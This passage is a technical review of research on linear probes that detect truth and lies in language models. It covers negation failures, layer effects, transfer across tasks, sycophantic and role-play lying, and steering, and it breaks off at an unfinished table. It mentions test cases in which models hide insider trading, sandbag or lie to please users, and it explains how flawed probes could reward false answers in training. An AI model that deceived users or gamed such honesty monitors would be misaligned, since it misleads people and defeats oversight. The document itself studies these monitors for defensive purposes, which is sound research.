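In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues on LLaMA 30b, the model named in their forum post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for example, performed worse on negated sentences, as already described. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that these probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences.

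Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that the truth direction exists but that probes fitted on affirmative sentences mix it with a second one. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

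If μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1), then four sentences lie at the corners of a square. The difference of means for the two affirmative sentences is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). For all four sentences, it is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

| Sentence | Truth | Point | Score along (2, 2) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru | false | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
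| Paris is not in Peru | true | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The direction fitted on affirmative sentences perfectly separates the true ones from the false ones, but it gives both negated sentences the same score. Adding negated sentences to the training data cancels the direction's second entry, and the remaining direction separates true from false across all four sentences.

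The second entry is positive for both sentences that pair Paris with France and negative for both that pair Paris with Peru, whether or not they contain "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a feature, which they called close association. In their 13B model, the directions that separate true from false sentences about cities are opposite for plain and negated sentences in the early layers, at right angles in later layers, and finally the same.

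Bürger and colleagues fitted the two vectors, t_G and t_P, to sentences on six topics and their negations, at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. True and false statements separated along t_G with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, including on topics left out of the fitting. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They found no third direction of similar size when they added German translations or sentences joined by "and" or "or".

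Their classifier combines t_G with a direction that detects negation, since affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs. It labelled 93.9% of statements correctly on topics it had not seen, compared with 84.8% for contrast-consistent search, but it was no better than logistic regression fitted to the same mix of statements (94.6%). So the gain on simple sentences comes mainly from including negations in the training data.

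The advantage was larger on role-play scenarios in which the model sometimes had a reason to lie, such as an estate agent hiding termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, the classifier reached 93.8%, mass-mean 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. The sample is small and excludes half of the 208 responses, which were ambiguous or fell into neither group. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, tested eight earlier probes on a harder kind of role-play. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

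Even in simple sentences, a probe can find signals other than t_G and t_P. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new linear probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics. A probe fitted on one topic may therefore pick up a correlate specific to that topic, which is why they balanced the topics in their training data.

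### From layer to layer

The two-direction account was based on results from one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a linear probe at each layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The statements they tested range from single facts to three-step arithmetic.

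| What the statement requires | Example | Truth direction's share of variance, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| One fact, negated | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
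| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | 1.1% |
| One arithmetic step | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two steps | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three steps | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

The examples with "and" and with counting are shortened. The last column gives the share of all variation in the activations that lies along each task's own truth direction. This share doesn't measure accuracy, since a direction with a small share can still separate the classes well, as it does for one-step arithmetic.

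Probes fitted on single affirmative facts were nearly perfect on new facts of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated facts was about 0, so they ranked nearly every true negated sentence below the false ones. In the middle layers, probes fitted the same way began to work on both affirmative and negated facts.

The equation from Bürger and colleagues explains the change. The direction fitted on affirmative sentences is proportional to t_G + t_P, and a true negated sentence sits at t_G − t_P. Multiplying the two gives

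(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so the sign depends on which vector is longer. If t_P is longer, true negated sentences get negative scores and the ranking reverses. If they are equally long, as in the square, the probe can't tell the negated sentences apart. If t_G is longer, it ranks them correctly.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each vector explains, which is roughly its squared length. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each explained about 0.33. By the middle of the network, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of truth directions. That seems fair, but the equation still holds across these layers, and only the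 relative lengths of the two vectors change.

A developer who chose a layer by the probe's accuracy on affirmative facts could easily pick an early layer, where the probe looks flawless. Training with that probe could then reward false negated sentences, much as with the reversed "larger than" probe.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

The layer at which probes could detect truth depended on the task. For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the probes scored almost perfectly in the early to middle layers. For arithmetic, they worked well only in much later layers. At layer 12, a probe for one-step sums scored only about 0.65 on new sums. Counting over five or six cities also required later layers. For counting over two, the probes worked as early as they did for simple facts, probably because the model can check the two cities separately without counting.

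Listing three cities in a sentence lowered the probes' accuracy, and listing four or five made little further difference. At layer 25, a probe fitted and tested on five-city sentences had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe fitted on two-city sentences, which have an almost identical template, scored 0.57 on the five-city ones. This suggests that the layer still represented truth for the longer lists, but along a different direction. In arithmetic, a probe fitted on two-step expressions scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

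These results don't establish that the model has no truth direction for hard sums. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could tell right sums from wrong ones, and their wrong answers are never more than 10 away from the right ones. A model of this size may not have computed the answer by the full stop. That can't explain the probe that scored 0.57 on five-city sentences. Given the 0.82 on the same sentences, the model had evidently computed something about the count. Longer tasks also have longer sentences, which could affect the directions in other ways.

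The results so far all come from statements presented on their own. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with instructions, putting "Is the following correct?" before each one and "Answer:" after it, and fitted new probes. For the three simplest factual tasks, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Probes fitted on bare statements often did much worse on the same facts when the question was added, with sharp drops at particular layers.

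But asking the model to judge the statements also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe fitted on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to the simple factual tasks when the statements stood alone, but averaged 0.96 when the model was asked to judge them. For a probe fitted on one-step arithmetic, the average rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Controls suggest that the improvement comes from the request to judge. Replacing that request with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright" also changed the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer. Transfer stayed poor on the harder counting tasks under every instruction. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes fitted on counting, not arithmetic.

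One interpretation is that a model computes something closer to a shared "correct or incorrect" signal when it has to give a verdict than when it is only reading. If so, a probe's readout may differ between writing an ordinary answer and judging a statement, and a probe used for training would have to be fitted in the setting where the training will use it.

### Reworded statements

When a probe fails on new wording, the model may still encode truth in a way the old probe doesn't detect. Haller and colleagues tried to exclude that explanation by both training and testing new probes on the reworded statements. If even a new probe does badly, true and false statements have become harder to separate in the model's activations.

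Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, inserted negations, translated statements into French and Spanish, and reordered sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unusual each changed statement was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives each token. If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Using models whose training text is public, they checked that sentences with high perplexity contain phrases that are rarer in that text.

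Across ten models from four families, AUROC fell as perplexity rose. It fell for linear probes, small neural networks and the method of asking the model whether the statement was true. On one dataset of simple facts where the researchers compared all three, it fell most steeply for asking the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the steepest decline was on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. That decline persisted when the researchers kept only questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so ignorance can't be the whole cause. Larger Llama models were no more robust.

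Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to the forms it had in the training text. Another possibility is that heavy typos make it harder to work out what a statement says, in which case separability falls partly because the model misreads the statement. The result is also slightly at odds with the German test by Bürger and colleagues, where a classifier fitted only on English lost just a few percentage points, though their German statements were simple and a native speaker had checked the translations. For a training target, the cause may matter less than the fact that the readout is least reliable on unusual sentences, which training can push a model towards producing.

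### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a network trained only to predict the next word might learn to mark statements as true or false because false statements tend to occur together. If one sentence on a page states that the moon landing was a hoax, the next is more likely to state that the earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

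A test of whether falsehoods cluster in real text used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked each reported event as having happened or not. About 2.1% of the clear cases were false. If falsehoods were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of pairs. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that. News is a narrow sample of the text language models are trained on, but the result is some evidence that falsehoods cluster.

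They then trained a very small transformer on sequences of four items: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both were random. Knowing whether the first was correct lets the model predict the second better, and with many possible attributes the saving per sequence approaches

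H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

That is 1 bit when half the sequences are correct but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The smaller reward was still enough for a truth direction to form. With ρ at 0.99, the network memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 training batches and at first predicted the correct attribute even when a sequence began with a false pair. The truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and the network's confidence on false sequences fell at about the same time.

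In the simplest version of the model, the network retrieves "Paris" from memory when it reads "France's capital" and adds it to the residual stream. It then subtracts the attribute that actually follows. The two cancel if they match; otherwise both remain and make the activation longer. The network then rescales every activation to the same length, as nearly all transformers do in some form. Suppose that length is 1, and that the rest of the activation also has length 1. On a false sequence, if each leftover part has length 1 and all three parts are at right angles, the total length is √3, and rescaling shrinks the rest to 1/√3, or about 0.58. On a true sequence the rest keeps its length of 1. The shrinkage makes the next prediction less confident on false sequences, and a linear probe can detect it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling step no linear probe could separate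 the true sequences from the false ones.

The same two phases appeared when they trained small transformers on ordinary sentences, one type of fact at a time. They also tested the prediction about context in Llama-3-8B. When completing a sentence about the language someone speaks, the model gave the correct language a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. Burns and colleagues had used the same weakness to mislead UnifiedQA. Adding the difference of means to Llama's activations at layer 11 tended to restore the correct answer, even when the preceding sentences were false.

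Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim that large models use it. The mechanism would explain a direction that works across many facts and influences what the model writes next. But in the small model, "true" means only that an attribute usually follows its subject in the training text. If a misconception appeared there more often than the correction, the circuit would mark the misconception as true.

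## Whether one truth direction serves across tasks and subjects

Facts about cities, sums and vocabulary are a small part of what a model can get right or wrong. A developer who wanted to reward truth would need a probe that also works when the model summarises articles, answers exam questions, retells film plots or judges whether an act was wrong. Some researchers have found probes that keep working on unfamiliar tasks, and take this as evidence that models have a general truth direction. Others have found that probes fail when the task changes, and conclude that models have many truth directions, each tied to a kind of task.

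### Training on many datasets

Researchers often trained early truth probes on a single dataset, commonly TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models answer truthfully. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The probe classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct did better on those eight datasets, averaging 63.3%.

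They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They fitted probes on 41 and tested them on the other eight, which came from three kinds of task absent from the training data: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing a passage. A difference-of-means probe averaged 70.5% accuracy on these eight, compared with 69.2% for logistic regression and 64.8% for asking the model. On another model, Mistral 7B, the difference-of-means probe reached 77.1%. Accuracy generally rose as they added kinds of task, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This would be expected if each dataset has its own correlates of truth and training on varied datasets makes them cancel out.

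It is still unclear how universal this direction is. Logistic regression reached 79.1% when the training data also included examples from the eight test datasets, so about ten points of accuracy depended on having seen the task. Liu and colleagues also trained the probe on a combination of activations rather than a single one. They picked the most informative attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from across the network and joined their outputs into one long list. And GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers, so the probe might partly detect GPT-4's style. Measuring how well a classifier can do from wording alone on the eight test datasets would show how much this matters.

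### More capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that a probe may fail to transfer because of the model rather than the probe. They fitted four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted the topics on which the AUROC exceeded 0.5 for each model.

| Model | Topics with transfer to negations |
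|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but the criterion for success is weak, since an AUROC of 0.51 would meet it. Bao and colleagues also probed only one layer per model. A probe trained only on affirmative statements reverses on negated ones at some layers but not others, so some of the difference between models may come from how far each had processed the statement by the chosen layer. This concern is greatest for Llama 2 7B. They chose layers using the ratio of the variation between true and false statements to the variation within each group, and for this model the ratio had a clear peak on only one topic.

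A control with random weights gives firmer support for some kind of truth direction. Probes on the trained Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on statements about animals. When Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random ones, the same kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes couldn't create the distinction on their own, so it must have come from pretraining.

Using the same 8B model, Bao and colleagues fitted probes on all their single statements and tried them on other formats. The probes transferred to statements joined by "and". They also transferred to statements joined by "or", though less well on three topics. They worked to some extent on multiple-choice exam questions, trivia questions and questions about a supplied passage. Adding worked examples with wrong answers to the prompt hardly changed their performance on the exam questions. They also ranked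 exam answers better than probes fitted on the exam questions themselves. Perhaps the labels match what the model has computed more often for the single statements than for the exam questions, because the model gets nearly all the simple facts right.

Transfer to the question datasets was still weaker than transfer to logical variants. Poulis and colleagues say the cause could be the range of subjects, ambiguous questions or the number of steps needed to find an answer. The number of steps is a plausible explanation because, in their own results, transfer failed when statements involved counting, even though every statement was about the location of cities.

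Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter answers. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. The filter was useful because only about a fifth of the answers it rejected were correct, but more than a third of those it accepted were wrong.

### A model's own answers

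The strongest evidence against a single direction comes from a different set-up, in which the model answers a question itself, a checker marks the answer correct or incorrect, and a probe must predict the mark from the model's activations.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed four models on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense puzzles and the sentiment of film reviews. How well the probe worked depended heavily on which token it read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, it works best at "Hartford" rather than at the end of the sentence. For Mistral 7B Instruct, reading the exact answer instead of the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

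When they tested each probe on the other datasets, most scores were above 0.5, which at first looks like support for a general direction. But they scored transfer as

max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

so a probe that ranked another dataset almost perfectly backwards would count as a success. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.8. This is reasonable for finding out whether two datasets share a direction, but it hides the failure that would do most damage in training.

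Orgad and colleagues also compared the probes with a much simpler check. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. The check takes the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, which tends to be low when the model was unsure of part of the answer. On datasets the probes weren't trained on, they rarely did better than this check. The exceptions were mostly cases where the training and test datasets call on similar skills, such as trivia and facts about films. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms rather than a universal one.

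The comparison shows that a transferred probe is often no more useful than a measure of confidence. Two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes, so this doesn't establish that the probe is measuring confidence. It could be detecting some other shared signal.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked at the probes' weights as well as their scores. They used seven datasets and three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for general trivia transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics were mostly isolated. To compare the directions, Azizian and colleagues computed their cosine similarity,

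cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5. Two trivia datasets, whose probes transferred well, were above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

They also fitted probes with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, so each probe uses a limited set of the activation's entries. This didn't reduce accuracy. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of their entries, while the pairs that transferred well shared more than 30%.

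"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these angles, since a cosine just below 0.5 corresponds to about 60 degrees. But Azizian and colleagues also ran tests that don't depend on angles. When they fitted a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially whichever dataset they left out. A more flexible probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better than a linear one. They also couldn't recover a good probe for the seventh task from a weighted sum of the other six directions.

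These results conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Liu and colleagues also lost accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, and they had 41 training datasets to average over, while Azizian and colleagues had six. The false answers in Liu and colleagues' data were also mostly chosen or written by someone else, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the model's own mistakes. The model presumably gave those mistakes fairly high probability, so its activations may contain a weaker signal that they are wrong.

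### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both sides draw conclusions that don't follow from how well probes transfer. A probe may fail to transfer because the fitting procedure missed a general direction, and good transfer doesn't rule out other directions that work in only one domain. The paper proposes that a model has truth directions at many levels of generality, and that a probe fitted on one domain picks up a mixture of them.

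To test this, they built datasets for five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying. Each pair below shows the contrast a probe has to detect.

| Domain | True or honest | False or deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |
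| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a wrongful act | "This is not wrong", about a wrongful act |
| Sycophantic lying | The model's own answer is A, the user suggests A, and it answers A. | The model's own answer is A, the user suggests D, and it answers D. |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Under a prompt to act dishonest, a false statement | Under a prompt to act dishonest, a true statement |

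The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, about 1,200 of each, and the researchers filtered them by hand. They took the ethical examples from an existing dataset.

For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics exam questions without any context, then repeated each question with a short biography of a supposed expert who favours a particular answer. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to please the user 8.5% of the time. Each of these lies is paired with an honest answer to the same question with the same biography, but with the expert favouring the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish the lies from the honest answers by detecting agreement.

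The expectation-inverted examples put existing true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label a true statement as the lie. That label is debatable, but it separates what is true from what the user expects to hear.

Their main experiments used logistic regression on layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, with activations averaged over the model's response. The AUROC was above 0.95 within every domain. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. These probes also worked on some of the earlier tests of deception, in which a model hides insider trading, underperforms on purpose or lies while playing a role.

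The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer in the other direction was also poor, with the sycophancy probe scoring 0.60 on definitional statements and the expectation-inverted probe scoring about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

True statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted examples, so a readout of literal truth would rank these examples almost perfectly backwards, while a readout of honesty as Ying and colleagues define it would rank them almost perfectly correctly. A score near 0.55 fits neither. The 0.28 is easier to interpret. Reversed, that probe would score 0.72, so it must have picked up something related to literal truth, with the sign that its labels required.

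Ying and colleagues then fitted one probe on all the domains. It did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. So one direction separates honest from deceptive examples in all of them, even though fitting a probe on a single domain didn't produce it.

### Why probes at right angles can agree

Ordinary cosine similarity treats all the entries of an activation alike. But activations vary a lot along some dimensions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights on dimensions that hardly vary have little effect on its scores. In the data of Ying and colleagues, the activations had 8,192 entries but fewer than 200 effective dimensions. They therefore weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary, using the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

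cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, true and false together.

Two probes can be at right angles and still classify almost all activations alike. For example, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. If the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is 100 − 1 = 99. The denominator is √(100 + 1) × √(100 + 1) = 101, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Both probes give the activation (10, 1) a positive score (11 and 9) and the activation (−10, 1) a negative score (−9 and −11).

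Ying and colleagues compared Mahalanobis and ordinary cosine similarity with how well probes transferred between domains. For each pair of domains, they measured the similarity between the two probes and the AUROC of one domain's probe on the other domain. A linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosines accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosines.

This fit is less surprising than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine of two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the test data. One of the probes was fitted to that kind of data and separates it almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well. The measure shows which probes agree, but not why the model encodes sycophancy differently from facts.

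Three of the researchers worked out the mathematics in a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. If the classes are equally large and the scores within each follow a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

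where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If a probe fitted on the test domain separates its classes very widely, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe approaches

s / √(4 + s²)

Both curves are S-shaped, and plotting one against the other produces a nearly straight line. The last column below gives values from the line 0.5 + cosine / √π.

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
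|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The follow-up found the same near-linear relationship in three models and 24 datasets, some unrelated to truth, with R² above 0.93 throughout. Ordinary cosine similarity fell as low as 0.06. The fit was looser, at 0.79, for difference-of-means probes. The method needs labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone who has those can measure the probe's AUROC directly. Developers therefore can't use it to predict how a probe will perform on a kind of deception for which nobody has collected examples yet.

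Probes can agree even when the ordinary cosines between them are low. This weakens the geometric argument of Azizian and colleagues, as well as the evidence from the near right angles that Poulis and colleagues found after adding instructions to their prompts. But both groups also tested transfer directly and found that performance dropped, which a different way of measuring angles can't explain.

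### Erasing directions

The joint probe is evidence for a direction that works everywhere. To find directions that work in only some domains, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and examined what was left. Removing a direction w from an activation x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

If w is (2, 0) and x is (2.5, 4), the fraction is 5/4, so x′ is (2.5, 4) − (2.5, 0) = (0, 4). The first entry is now zero, so later probes can't use it. In iterative nullspace projection, researchers fit a probe, remove its direction, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones.

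Ying and colleagues first fitted probes on all domains together. The first five directions each worked well across the domains, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. They removed these directions, then others that several domains shared, and then fitted probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions still separated true from false in their own domain but were close to chance in the others.

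It isn't clear that these last directions have anything to do with truth. A feature that happens to correlate with truth in only one dataset would look the same, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written statements may contain spurious features. Bürger and colleagues had found a similar remainder in statements about cities, as described earlier.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which removes the information that linear probes need to predict a chosen label. They erased one kind of truth at a time and fitted new probes on the others. These probes were still nearly perfect on their own domains, so the kinds of truth don't all depend on a single direction. If they did, erasing empirical truth would also have ruined the definitional probe. But some of the transfer among the remaining kinds disappeared, which shows that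 the kinds have something in common. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased domain and the domain used for fitting.

This pattern suggests that the domains overlap in different combinations. Ying and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of these overlaps to their results, and directions shared by three to six domains had the largest roles in it. I would put more weight on the erasure results than on this estimate, because the fitting procedure favours sharing. It penalises the total number of dimensions, and a dimension shared by six domains adds no more to the penalty than one that serves a single domain.

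### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Each question had its correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. The measure was the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along domain-specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer was originally ten times as likely as the wrong one, the domain-specific directions would make it about 10.5 times as likely, and the general direction about 9.3 times. The effects were larger, around +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. So steering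 changed the model's confidence but rarely changed which answer it favoured. The domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that controlling it requires specific ones. Marks and Tegmark's number-comparison probes provide weak evidence of the same split, but only in the 13-billion-parameter model. There, the probe that was better at classifying translations had less effect when used to steer the model on them.

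Ying and colleagues point out a confound in the experiment. All the test questions are factual, and so are most of the datasets behind the specific directions. The general direction also had to separate sycophantic answers from honest ones, so it includes variation that has little to do with factual recall. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The general direction may therefore have failed because it matched the test poorly rather than because it was general. A fairer comparison would also steer the model on questions where a user pushes it towards a wrong answer, or use a general direction fitted only on many kinds of fact. The result also comes from one small model, and the effects are modest.

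### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues fitted probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and found that they detected sycophantic lying better before post-training than after. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. A third, smaller Llama model showed the same kind of drop. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so it depends partly on how one fits the probe.

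They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But they didn't test whether the change in activations causes the change in behaviour, and post-training could produce both independently.

Other training has instead made a probe more accurate. Liu and colleagues trained their Llama model to judge whether answers were true, then applied the logistic regression probe they had fitted before that training. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose from 69.2% to 75.2%. So training can move a model's activations towards or away from a probe's direction, even when it doesn't use the probe's score.

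### One concept or a sum of several

A probe that works in every domain it was fitted on might be reading one concept, or it might be adding up several unrelated signals. Suppose a model encodes the truth of facts in the first entry of its activations and the honesty of its replies to users in the second:

| Example | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
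| False fact | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| Honest reply | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Sycophantic reply | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The difference of means for the facts is (2, 0), which can't separate the replies. Fitting on all four examples gives (0.5, 0.5) − (−0.5, −0.5) = (1, 1), which separates both pairs. As in the results of Ying and colleagues, there is no transfer from one domain to the other, but a joint probe works in both. Yet the model in this example has no signal common to facts and replies, and the joint probe combines two separate signals.

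Joint probes could find five directions, not just one, even if the domains shared no truth signal. Each domain might have several signals of its own, and each probe could combine a different one from each domain.

Azizian and colleagues found that one probe fitted on all seven tasks performed about as well as a probe made by adding together the weights of seven separate ones. They take this as confirmation that the seven directions are nearly at right angles, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere. But the result can't distinguish one concept from several, because if all seven probes had found the same direction, adding them would give a longer version of that direction, which would work just as well. Their finding that a probe fitted on six tasks does poorly on the seventh is better evidence that the joint probe is a sum of separate directions.

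Leaving a domain out of the fitting is a more telling test, because a probe that only adds up separate signals would have none for the missing domain. A probe fitted on one of the five kinds of truth works on the others, so they do have something in common, though it could be a correlate of truth, such as how plausible a statement sounds. But in the chat models, probes fitted on four kinds of truth at once scored only about 0.6 on sycophantic lying, so the joint probe's success there could easily come from adding a separate signal.

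A sum would also help explain why the general direction steers badly. In the example, adding (2, 0) to the false fact at (−1, 0) gives (1, 0), where the true fact lies. Adding twice the joint direction, (2, 2), gives (1, 2). The first entry is now right, but the second has moved to a value that never occurs among facts, which may affect the model's later layers in some unrelated way. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that general directions may be superpositions of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output.

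For a developer, the difference matters most on tasks outside the probe's training data. A sum of signals can monitor the domains it covers. But if the model encoded truth about medicine in a third entry, the probe (1, 1, 0) would give true and false medical claims the same score. A reward based on that score would not favour the true ones, and any medical answer that also moved the first two entries would earn or lose reward for reasons unrelated to medicine.

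## Truth, belief and the expected answer

A probe could separate true statements from false ones in every domain and still measure something other than truth. Six properties of a statement are easy to confuse, because they mostly go together in the datasets researchers use:

- It is true.
- The model takes it to be true, as far as one can tell from what the model says and does when it has no reason to mislead.
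- Most people would say it.
- A character in the text believes it.
- It sounds plausible, meaning that it reads like ordinary text.
- The task calls for it as an answer.

A probe tested only on sentences like "Paris is in France" could be tracking almost any of these properties. The statements below distinguish them, since any two columns differ in at least one row.

| Statement and setting | True | Model takes it to be true | Most people would say it | A character believes it | Sounds plausible | Task calls for it |
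|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
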